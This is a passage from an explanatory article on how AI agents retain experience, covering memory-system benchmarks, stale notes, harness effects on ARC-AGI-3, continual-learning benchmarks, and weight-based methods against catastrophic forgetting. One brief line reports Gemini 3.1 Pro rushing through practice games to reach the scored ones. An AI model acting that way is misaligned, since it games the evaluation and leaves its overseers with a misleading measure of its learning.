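where *P* is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, *F* is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out, and *λ* is the outdated facts' share of everything the judges check. Suppose a good film recommendation should reflect three current tastes and avoid one that the user has dropped. An answer that reflects all four has *P* = 1, *F* = 0 and *λ* = ¼, so it scores 75%. An ordinary memory test would give it full marks.

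A-Mem was among the best systems at remembering facts, but its score fell from 72% after a week to 41% after three months, and MemoBase's fell from 44% to 15%. On questions that required combining several memories, such as calculating what was left of a monthly budget, no system scored above 11% after three months. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong answers to such questions, and in every one the agent had retrieved only some of the facts it needed.

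All of the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, and a better model would probably have scored higher with the same notes. But even a better model couldn't calculate what is left of a budget from notes that include only half of the expenses. Uddin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and other newer models without a memory system, giving them as much of the raw conversation as would fit in their context windows. After three months, those models scored only 17–23% on remembering facts. Four of the six memory systems did better, the exceptions being Mem0 and MemoBase. At making recommendations, the newer models beat the memory systems on average. So over a few months of conversation, the better memory systems retain facts more reliably than a long context does, but they don't seem to be better for predicting what the user would like.

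### When the facts change

A wrong note can be worse than no note. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each of a series of tasks. The tool recorded in its memory worked for a while, but then the right tool changed without any announcement. After a full reversal, an agent that kept every old note succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory.

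In their explanation, the harness retrieves the outdated note with probability *ξ* and the agent follows it with probability *η*. The agent's failure rate is then at least *ξη* higher than it would be if the note had been dropped from memory. If *ξ* is 80% and *η* is 90%, the difference is at least 72 percentage points. Memory does more harm than good when *ξη* is greater than the benefit of the notes that are still correct.

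However, Zhou and colleagues used a fixed program instead of a language model to make the choices, so that only the memory would vary. The result shows what stale notes do to an agent that follows them mechanically. A language model might notice that the bakery's latest email contradicts the note, and then *η* would be much lower. The figures of 21% and 31% therefore show that memory can hurt, but are a poor estimate of how often it does.

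In the simulation, the agent also scored 21% when it replaced each old note with the latest one. It recorded a tool only after succeeding with it, so it kept trying the old tool, failing, and having nothing new to record. Zhou and colleagues instead had the agent count these failures. After enough of them, it archived the note and stopped consulting it when choosing a tool, and its success rate rose to 95%.

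Zhou and colleagues also tested a real language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a benchmark by Hu and colleagues in which later statements contradict earlier ones. The model answered 58% of questions correctly when every statement was kept, and 89% when outdated statements were either archived or simply replaced. But with archiving, it scored only 4% when a question required combining several facts, and 0% when the list of facts grew from 6,000 tokens to 262,000. So removing outdated facts helps a great deal with simple questions but does little to help the model find and connect the right facts.

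Agents can lose useful information when they replace old notes. *AMBER* (2026) studied agents that use websites and found that when they overwrote their memory, only 7.5% of runs still had the website's feedback after three steps. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their notes. *PACMI* (2026) found that a model that rewrote its memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past, because it had erased the earlier values.

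An agent should keep old notes but mark them as out of date. The hard part is recognising which notes a new message affects. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model that edited its own store ranked the current version of a fact first 95% of the time, but only 71% of the time when new messages used short forms of names. If the wholesaler's notes are about "Harbour Street Bakery Ltd" and the latest email is about "Harbour Street", the search may miss the old entry, and the agent will then leave it uncorrected.

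Weaknesses here differ among the commercial and open-source products and can change from one release to the next. According to *StaleBench*, an update to Mem0 dropped the step that decides which of two conflicting facts is current. Graphiti still makes that decision but doesn't use it when retrieving facts. In *MoM* (2026), the share of Mem0's answers that were outdated on Hu and colleagues' test rose from 44% to 59% as the history grew about fortyfold. Mem0's designers meant it for conversations, though, not for long lists of contradictory facts.

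Better retrieval wouldn't remove every error. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions. The model got 36 wrong, and AI judges said it had lost track of the current state in 16 of those. But it got 88% right, which suggests that most errors in complete memory systems arise before the model starts to answer.

### One model, two harnesses

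Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is the most striking case of memory changing a score, but the two scores come from different settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second two levels lower.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
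| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Standard harness, the model gets all the information it needs to solve a game, but it has to decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations. At maximum effort, the whole test cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness, probably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

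OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played the benchmark's games in July. After every move, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to figure out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

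Both changes preserve state, and Astra's weights were the same on both harnesses, so keeping state probably explains most of the 36-point gap at maximum effort. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so part of the gap could come from Astra working in an unfamiliar format. Neither organisation reports a score with only one of the two changes. With effort set to none, in the bottom row of the table, Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added over 60 points, so preserved reasoning may not explain the whole gain. That row is weak evidence, though, because Astra oddly did better on the Standard harness with no effort than with low effort.

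The better model mattered at least as much as the better memory. On the Standard harness, Sol had scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points without the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% and so credited the model with the harness's contribution. But the harness doesn't account for the whole difference either, since Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games even with both memory settings on.

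Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and much of the gain may come from things the harness does besides helping the model remember.

Relying on written notes hurt Astra's performance a lot, while Belcak and colleagues' agents did nearly as well with notes alone, probably because the two kinds of task keep their state in different places. A programming agent that has lost its earlier reasoning can look at the code to see what it has already done. In an unfamiliar game, the player's theory of the rules exists only in its reasoning, and if the notes leave part of that out, the player can't recover it by looking at the screen. The wholesaler's agent would face both situations, since it can always look up an unpaid invoice again but would lose its theory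 of why a customer has stopped paying unless it wrote a good enough note.

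## Do current models get better with experience?

Ordinary benchmarks don't show whether a model learns from experience, because testers clear the context after every problem and report only the share it solved. In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa of UC Berkeley compares this to watching someone do two things in a row and pretending they forgot the first before starting the second.

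### Why a high score doesn't show learning

Suppose two models each write reports for the same ten clients, and the bookkeeper marks every report out of 100. The first model averages 80 and the second 65. She then has both models write the ten reports again, but wipes their memory before each client. The first model averages 80 again, so nothing it picked up from one client helped with the next. The second drops to 50.

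Learning gain is a system's score with experience minus its score without it. The first model's gain is 0 and the second's is 15. She would still be right to use the first model today, but the second might be the better choice after a hundred clients if it kept improving.

She needs the second run because scores can rise without any learning. If the last three clients happened to have simple accounts, both models would do better on them even with their memory wiped. Subtracting one run's scores from the other's removes that effect.

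Gain can also mislead, because a system with a low starting score has more room to improve. One correction is to divide the gain by the largest possible gain. The second model could have gained at most 100 − 50 = 50 points, so its gain of 15 points was 15/50 = 30% of the maximum.

### Six jobs with a hidden pattern

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured learning gain on six sequences of problems. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through the problems. Existing tests couldn't supply these sequences, because solving one question in a mathematics exam does little to help with the next. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that practice should help.

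| Task | Length | What experience can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a database | 40 questions | How the tables are organised |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those silent at the moment |
| Fixing bugs | 19 bugs in two codebases | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
| Predicting survival from a fictional disease | 20 datasets from five studies | Which traits predict survival in every study |
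| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How fast sales grow for each kind of product and store |

In the database task, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. The score for a correct answer is the share of queries left unused, so an agent that uses three scores 80%. The tables have unhelpful names, and one product group lists prices in cents while the others use dollars. An agent that remembers these details can answer later questions with fewer queries. After question 20, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

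Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of retaining experience. Plain context keeps the whole history in the context window. With the notepad, the model writes its own notes. Mem0 extracts and retrieves memories automatically, and ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex compact the conversation when it gets long. In the results below, reward measures performance with experience, on a scale where GPT-5.4 scores 0% with no experience and a perfect system scores 100%. Gain measures how much a system improved with experience, as a percentage of the most it could have improved.

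| Model | System | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
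| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain context | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15 |

Current models do learn from experience, but the best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues also conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE, which cost more than three times as much and gained less than half as much, but it only tied with Mem0 on gain. Mem0 leads plain context by 22.4% to 18.9% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where the figures differ a little from the paper's.

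Asawa guesses that memory systems do no better because a model may rely on what it has already written down, which makes it slower to adjust to new information. The length of the test probably matters too. No sequence has more than 120 problems, so plain context has to hold far less than the food wholesaler's half-year of records. Memory systems did better in *SCLATE* (2026), which simulated 30 workdays with ten models. Every memory set-up scored higher than no memory, although adding a separate memory product gave a lower score than the harness's own memory in 11 of 50 comparisons.

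### Where the gains came from

All twelve systems that Asawa and colleagues tested did better with experience on the database, the radio channels and the sales forecasts, though ACE barely improved on the radio channels. On each of the other three tasks, four to seven of the systems did worse with experience.

Much of the benefit on the first three tasks can come from remembering facts. For example, once an agent has a list of the radio channels, it can keep reporting the silent ones. With plain context, Sonnet 4.6's average score on that task rose from 0.22 to 0.41 out of 1. Forecasting sales takes more judgment, but the retailer in the task discards its old data, so an agent that has several years of figures has an advantage over one with only last year's. These gains are closer to remembering a fact, such as the bakery's dislike of charts, than to developing judgment, such as the bookkeeper's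 feel for a new client.

Poker depends more on that kind of judgment, because the agent has to work out an opponent's strategy from how they bet. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) over the 120 hands when it started each hand with no memory, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. The best system, Claude Code, won 343. Asawa and colleagues estimate that an expert who knew each opponent's strategy would win about 1,140.

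Small differences in poker don't mean much, however, because Asawa and colleagues ran each system only once without memory. In four of those runs, GPT-5.4 had no plain context, notepad, Mem0 or ACE to draw on, so it should have played about equally well, but its winnings ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds. Sonnet's loss of about 200 is too large to explain by this variation, but most of the other gains and losses in poker could be noise.

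Gain alone can be misleading. On the disease task, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain of any system but also the worst score, because it had done so badly without experience.

Asawa and colleagues describe two typical failures, one of which is overreacting to the latest result. An agent forecasting furniture sales decided that it had predicted too many king-size bed frames for New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. It then decided that this was too low and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. A person would probably have tried something in between. The agent was forecasting well overall, with scores above 0.93 out of 1.

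The other failure is ignoring knowledge the agent already has. By the fifteenth disease dataset, one agent had seen three earlier studies that measured traits such as family history and education. The new dataset didn't include those traits, so the agent needed the earlier evidence to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 groups of patients. It had the relevant information in its notepad, but decided that these groups came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate.

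But the disease task may be unusually hard to learn from, because the agent never finds out how accurate its estimates were and can only compare one study with another. Asawa himself says that a test of continual learning needs some form of feedback.

The 25% figure also understates what the systems learned, because nobody could reach 100%. A perfect score on the database task would require answering even the first question without looking at the data. We can't yet compare the models with people, because Snorkel AI is still measuring human performance on some of the tasks. The tested models are also several releases old now.

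### Learning one thing without spoiling another

Researchers use "plasticity" to mean the ability to take in new information and "stability" to mean the ability to keep using old information. A system can easily have one without the other. For example, agents that overwrite their old notes gain plasticity but lose stability.

Asawa and colleagues measured stability on the first problem after conditions changed, when an agent had only its earlier experience to go on. They measured plasticity on the problems that followed, once the agent had some feedback. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's gain with plain context came from plasticity. Its earlier experience barely helped when the opponent or the database changed. Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new conditions. Notes may therefore carry lessons between jobs better than the overall results suggest.

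*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes another benchmark, AgentCL, which Shu and colleagues designed to test agents' memory and whether they can combine what they learned from different tasks. It uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, which make it easier to see whether a lesson from one kind of task helps or harms performance on another.

Storing lessons outside the weights avoids catastrophic forgetting, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the trade-off between learning quickly and retaining old lessons just moves to the memory store. An agent that saves new notes freely learns fast but fills the store with duplicates and contradictions, which make it less likely to find old lessons even if they are still there.

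*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that skills an agent learns on one kind of task can lower its performance on others. An agent repaired several families of code over 12 rounds and saved the skills that passed its tests. Its average performance was 0.713 when it could use every skill on every family, and 0.816 when it could use each skill only on the family it came from, with everything else the same. In another 27 pairs of runs, the agent with restricted skills scored 0.063 higher than the one with shared skills and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so sharing skills was slightly worse than learning nothing.

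Our bookkeeper would face a similar problem if her software applied what it learned from bakeries to law firms. But if it kept the two completely separate, it couldn't learn anything true of both, and her advantage with a forty-first client depends on such lessons.

### Ten attempts at a board game

To test learning with a single long task, the research organisation Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player uses cards to explore a wilderness. The game needs very little spatial reasoning, and few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies in training.

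In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the model plays the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours and contain 21 objectives. It receives the rules but has to discover which achievements count. It normally plays ten times, and its score is the better of the last two attempts, so the first eight are practice. The harness compacts the context several times in each playthrough, and the model can reliably keep specific information only in its notes.

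Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, models' scores stayed flat even over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they played better from the start.

The models kept making the same basic mistake of taking too much damage. In this game, damage takes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, which left them little time to complete objectives.

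The models also experimented too little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and a strong deck can score twice as much as a weak one, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes ended practice games as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted. So the models had trouble gathering useful experience as well as remembering it, and better storage wouldn't help an agent that had never tried the best deck.

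Epoch also gave the models a strategy guide written with an experienced player's advice. The guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later one with specific steps helped more. Expert notes helped but weren't enough to make the models play well, which suggests that poor play was a large part of the problem.

Epoch later measured learning gain directly. It ran each model for only two playthroughs, told it to score as high as possible immediately, and subtracted the number of objectives it completed from the number it completed after ten playthroughs. In July, the gains were either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained between two and three.

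This is a big change in three months, and the title of Epoch's July report is now out of date. Five objectives are almost a quarter of the total. But by then Epoch was also testing a version with helper agents and one that allowed an unusually powerful card, so better notes may not be the only reason for the best result.

### The card and the human players

According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile page for one of the test's researchers, GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts by exploiting that card. The card lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty, such as managing damage and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used it without working out how powerful it could be. Epoch banned the card in September and found that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models.

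Astra's trick was legitimate, and the best human player in Epoch's study used it too. Finding it may well have required learning from experience. But this one discovery can raise a score to the maximum without any other improvement in play. A model that found the trick in its first game would have a perfect score and no learning gain. Banning the trick makes the test a better measure of gradual improvement, but it also excludes an insight that a good learner might have had.

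In July and August, Epoch recruited 15 people to compare with the models, two of whom dropped out early. Participants had varying experience of the game, used nearly the same information as the models and earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Epoch offered a bonus for completing ten objectives, a level it labelled "better than AI". The highest human score so far is 21 out of 21. Since Astra's release, frontier models have, on average, outperformed the median person and have occasionally matched the best person.

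Epoch had to measure people's learning differently, because a person can play a game for the first time only once. It compared each person's first two games with their last two. People knew that the early games didn't count, so they might have tried less hard in them, which would have inflated their gain, though Epoch found no sign of this in the records of their play. A gain of five objectives therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing for a person as for a model.

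### Is the test fair to the models?

Epoch hired Generality Labs, an auditing organisation, to review the benchmark in July. The auditors admired the game tasks but thought the benchmark's set-up weakened it as a test of continual learning by keeping models from showing all they can do. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant stories instead of strategies and left contradictions in them.

The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs. Epoch declined the first two changes because it wants to know whether models can manage notes and compaction by themselves. It tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them after they made little difference. The auditors also wanted runs without notes or compaction. Epoch considered these impractical and instead used the two-playthrough runs, which reduce note-taking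 without removing it.

Epoch accepts that its test probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn, so its flat scores in July don't rule out some improvement with a better harness. Newer models did later learn by taking notes, which suggests that the set-up didn't prevent learning altogether, though Epoch also changed some of the instructions in the meantime. Measuring the most a model can learn is useful to a company willing to build a careful harness, while a test like Epoch's is more useful to someone like Patel, who wants an assistant that organises its own notes.

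More context didn't reliably help either. Epoch compared compacting the context at 250,000 tokens with compacting it near the model's full window. With the larger limit, Claude Fable 5 completed about 2.5 more objectives, but GPT-5.5 completed 2.8 fewer. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did slightly worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about the same.

### Twelve hours on one problem

Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, give a more optimistic account of how models learn. In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as speeding up software, proving theorems and writing professional reports. An agent could test its work freely and submit versions to a hidden judge for feedback. Human experts had spent an average of 57 hours on a task.

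Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. Individual runs went in jumps, with long periods of no progress, but the average over all the tasks followed a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid/*t*)^*β*).

Here *S*(*t*) is the average of the best scores achieved within *t* hours, *S*_max is the level at which the curve flattens out, *t*_mid is the time it takes to reach half that level, and *β* controls how steep the curve is. If *S*_max is 60, *t*_mid is two hours and *β* is 1, the average is 30 after two hours, 40 after four, 51 after twelve and 58 after seventy-two. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it looks like an S when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance.

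Zhu and colleagues explain the shape by imagining a task as a network of connected parts. Solving one part makes its neighbours easier to solve. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that an agent has already earned, then

d*x*/d(log *t*) = *βx*(1 − *x*).

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on (*x* is small), and slow at the end because little remains to be solved (1 − *x* is small). It depends on the logarithm of time because the theory assumes each further step in difficulty multiplies the searching needed.

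The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores. Scores from the first six and a half hours also predicted those from the rest of the twelve hours to within about one point. But other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the fit gives little support to this particular theory. The smooth rise also partly reflects how the scores are calculated, since a best score can never fall and averaging 134 of them smooths out the jumps. There is much less evidence for longer runs, since the 72-hour curve covers only 18 tasks and two models.

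Zhu and colleagues also report that learning speed doubles about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which models scored similarly at the first attempt, then measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025.

Newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so they weren't just trying more often. But models with similar first attempts may still differ in ability. A better programmer might write an equally bad first version but find the bugs sooner, without being any better at learning from experience. Two hours of work on 18 tasks is also too little to establish a general trend.

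### Learning or persistence?

An agent's best score can rise over repeated attempts even if it learns nothing, because each attempt is another chance to succeed by luck. If a two-hour attempt has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, six independent attempts have a 47% chance of finding at least one.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend twelve hours on each of 17 tasks: working continuously, or starting from scratch every two hours, with only the best of the six results counted. Continuous work scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. So the agent gained from keeping what it had done, and persistence alone can't explain its performance.

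Some of that gain was probably learning in the ordinary sense. On one task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis of a gravitational wave. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, but when feedback showed that it was weakest on the motion of the two black holes, it concentrated on that part and raised its score there from 64 to 89 within an hour.

However, the agent in the continuous run also kept its files. Someone who returns to a half-finished program will get further in two hours than someone who starts again, even if neither has become a better programmer. To separate learning from saved progress, researchers could delete the agent's work and keep its notes, or give it a new problem of the same kind. If the agent then did better than a fresh copy, it would have learned something that lasts beyond the job.

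A longer context did help Opus 4.8 in this setting. On 42 tasks, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve with a window of a million tokens instead of 200,000. In Epoch's game, the same model did slightly worse with a larger context. This may be because exact recall of earlier attempts helps more in a long technical project than in a game, but the harnesses also differ, so we can't be sure.

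Models can already learn quickly within one unfamiliar problem. On the levels of ARC-AGI-3 that it completed, Astra generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize. But a bookkeeper taking on a forty-first client has to carry experience over from one complete job to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* sets out a test of this for AI research. An agent works through a series of projects, running experiments and choosing a final solution for each. The test measures whether what the agent keeps from earlier projects changes where it starts on the next one, what it tries and how good its final solution is.

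## Can a deployed model learn by changing its weights?

The agents in these tests kept what they learned in their context or notes, and their weights stayed the same. Sutton, Javed, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the weights should change too. Developers can already change them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material, but this tends to damage abilities the model already had.

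### Two tasks and one weight

Imagine a network with a single weight, *w*. Its loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* + 1)² on task B. Training on A brings *w* to 1, where A's loss is 0 and B's is 4.

Now suppose a developer trains the network on B alone. B's loss falls to 0 as *w* reaches −1, but A's loss rises from 0 to 4. This is catastrophic forgetting, and it happens even though the training worked as it should. As *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains, training changes the weights to lower the new loss, without anything to keep the old loss low.

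The developer could add a penalty for moving away from the value that suited A. With a penalty of (*w* − 1)², training minimises

(*w* + 1)² + (*w* − 1)² = 2*w*² + 2,

which is lowest at *w* = 0. The loss is then 1 on each task, so the network is mediocre at both. Tripling the penalty gives *w* = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. A stronger penalty protects the old task at the expense of the new one.

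A large network has more room, because some of its weights matter a lot for A and others hardly matter at all. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, therefore gives each weight its own penalty:

*L*(*θ*) = *L*_B(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ^A)².

Here *L*_B is the loss on the new task, *θ*ᵢ is a weight, *θ*ᵢ^A is its value after training on A, and *λ* sets the overall strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the network's predictions on A would change if that weight moved. The penalty lets the network learn B mostly by changing weights that matter little for A. This works less well as tasks accumulate, because fewer weights are free to move.

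An article from IBM lists two other common strategies, replay and added capacity. Replay mixes old data, or an imitation of it, into the new training. In the one-weight example, training equally on A and B gives *w* = 0 again, but with billions of weights, training can often find a setting that does both tasks well. However, the developer has to keep the old data and pay to retrain on some of it at every update.

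Added capacity would give the example network a second weight, *v*, so that it uses *w* = 1 for task A and *w* + *v* for task B. With *v* = −2, both losses are zero. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does something similar for a language model by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but not for turning it into a motorcycle repair manual. The system must also determine when to use the extra weights. That's easy if they are for one client, but harder if they hold a lesson about food businesses in general.

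Keeping everything a model has learned isn't always the right aim either. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that a lifelong learner should match a model trained on all its tasks at once as closely as possible. In the example, *w* = 0 is a sensible compromise only if both tasks will keep coming up. If the bakery decides it likes charts after all, the model should forget the bakery's old preference.

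### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. Sutton's group demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024). In this line of work, the group trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a much simpler linear model.

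Part of the cause is that units in the network die. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. A unit dies when training moves its weights so far that the total is negative for every input, so it always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so training has no signal for repairing it. As units die, the network has fewer working units, even though its size hasn't changed.

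Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the loss. Networks kept learning when trained with the group's continual backpropagation, which also replaces a few of the least useful units every so often. The algorithm estimates a unit's usefulness from how active it is and how strongly later units depend on it. New units get random incoming weights, but their outgoing weights start at zero so that they don't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm doesn't replace a new unit until it has had time to become useful.

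In Sequoia Capital's interview with Sutton and Javed, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But preserving a network's ability to learn doesn't necessarily preserve what it has learned. In the one-weight example, better plasticity would help *w* reach −1 but wouldn't help with task A. Sutton could reply that new skills can use fresh units, so the useful old units don't have to change. That may well help, but ordinary training still changes the old units, and the group's networks were tiny compared with a modern language model. His claim is a reasonable bet for a research company, but there is little evidence for it so far.

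### Weights that change at different speeds

Two designs from Google Research try to build learning during use into the network itself. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model whose own weights stay fixed. The memory network learns to produce a value *v*ₜ when it receives a key *k*ₜ, and its loss is the squared difference between what it produces and the right value:

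ℓₜ = ‖*M*(*k*ₜ) − *v*ₜ‖².

As the model reads, it updates the memory's weights by

*S*ₜ = *m* *S*ₜ₋₁ − *b* ∇ℓₜ, *M*ₜ = (1 − *f*) *M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ.

∇ℓₜ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the loss, and *b* sets the size of the step. *S*ₜ also includes a fraction *m* of the previous correction, so a surprising passage keeps affecting the memory for a while afterwards. The number *f* sets how quickly old content fades. If the memory predicts charts in the bakery's report but the text contains an instruction to leave them out, the loss and the change are both large. A repeat of the instruction causes a much smaller change.

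*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest Titans model had 760 million weights. After fine-tuning, Titans scored above 90% on BABILong, a test that requires combining facts scattered through a long document, even when the document was a million tokens long.

Google's later work on Nested Learning takes the idea further with a design called Hope. In a Transformer, attention adapts to every new token while the weights stay fixed. Hope adds blocks that update at rates between these two. Some update after every short stretch of text and others only after much longer ones, so the slower blocks can keep patterns that the faster ones would soon overwrite. The largest version had 1.3 billion weights. A fine-tuned version of Hope scored above 90% on BABILong at 10 million tokens, a length that would fit the food wholesaler's half-year of records. On short texts, however,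 ordinary attention was better at exact recall.

The experiment closest to current systems used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The researchers replaced its fixed blocks with ones that update at several speeds, then trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in its input. With in-context learning alone, it largely lost the first language after it was given the second. With three speeds of updating, it scored almost as well as when it had only one language to learn.

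This is good evidence that a network can store useful information in its own weights while it reads. But the tests mostly measure memory within one very long input. Someone would have to save the changed weights to carry them from one day to the next, and nobody has reported what happens to such a model after a year of doing this. Gabe Goodhart of IBM thinks the results don't solve forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales reduces it.

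Titans and Hope are forms of test-time training, in which a model trains a little on its input while in use. A simpler form, In-place TTT, resets the weights after each input. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and found little or no improvement from one stage of the tests to the next. This is unsurprising, since the reset erases what the model learned from the previous input.

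Sparse memory fine-tuning keeps its updates but limits how many weights they change. Jessy Lin, now at Engram, and colleagues developed it in 2025. The model has a huge table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. To teach the model a new fact, training changes only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. In their experiments, teaching a model new facts lowered its score on general-knowledge questions by 11% with this method, 71% with LoRA, and 89% when training could change every weight. Even an 11% loss would be a serious problem if it recurred with every batch of new facts.

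### Moving a lesson out of the context

A model that has the bakery's preference in its context already behaves correctly, so a developer could train the model to behave the same way without the note. This is self-distillation. The model with the note acts as teacher, and the model without it is the student. For a fact *f* and a prompt *x*, training reduces

Σ_y *p*_teacher(*y* | *f*, *x*) log [ *p*_teacher(*y* | *f*, *x*) / *p*_student(*y* | *x*) ],

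where *y* runs over the possible next tokens. The sum is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Since the target is the model's own behaviour, the weights shouldn't have to move as far as they would to imitate somebody else's text, and smaller moves generally cause less forgetting.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how well this and other methods work over a series of updates in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They made up facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained Qwen3-4B on twenty of them, one after another. Then they asked it about the first nineteen. Some questions required the model to use a fact, such as by working out that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

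| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
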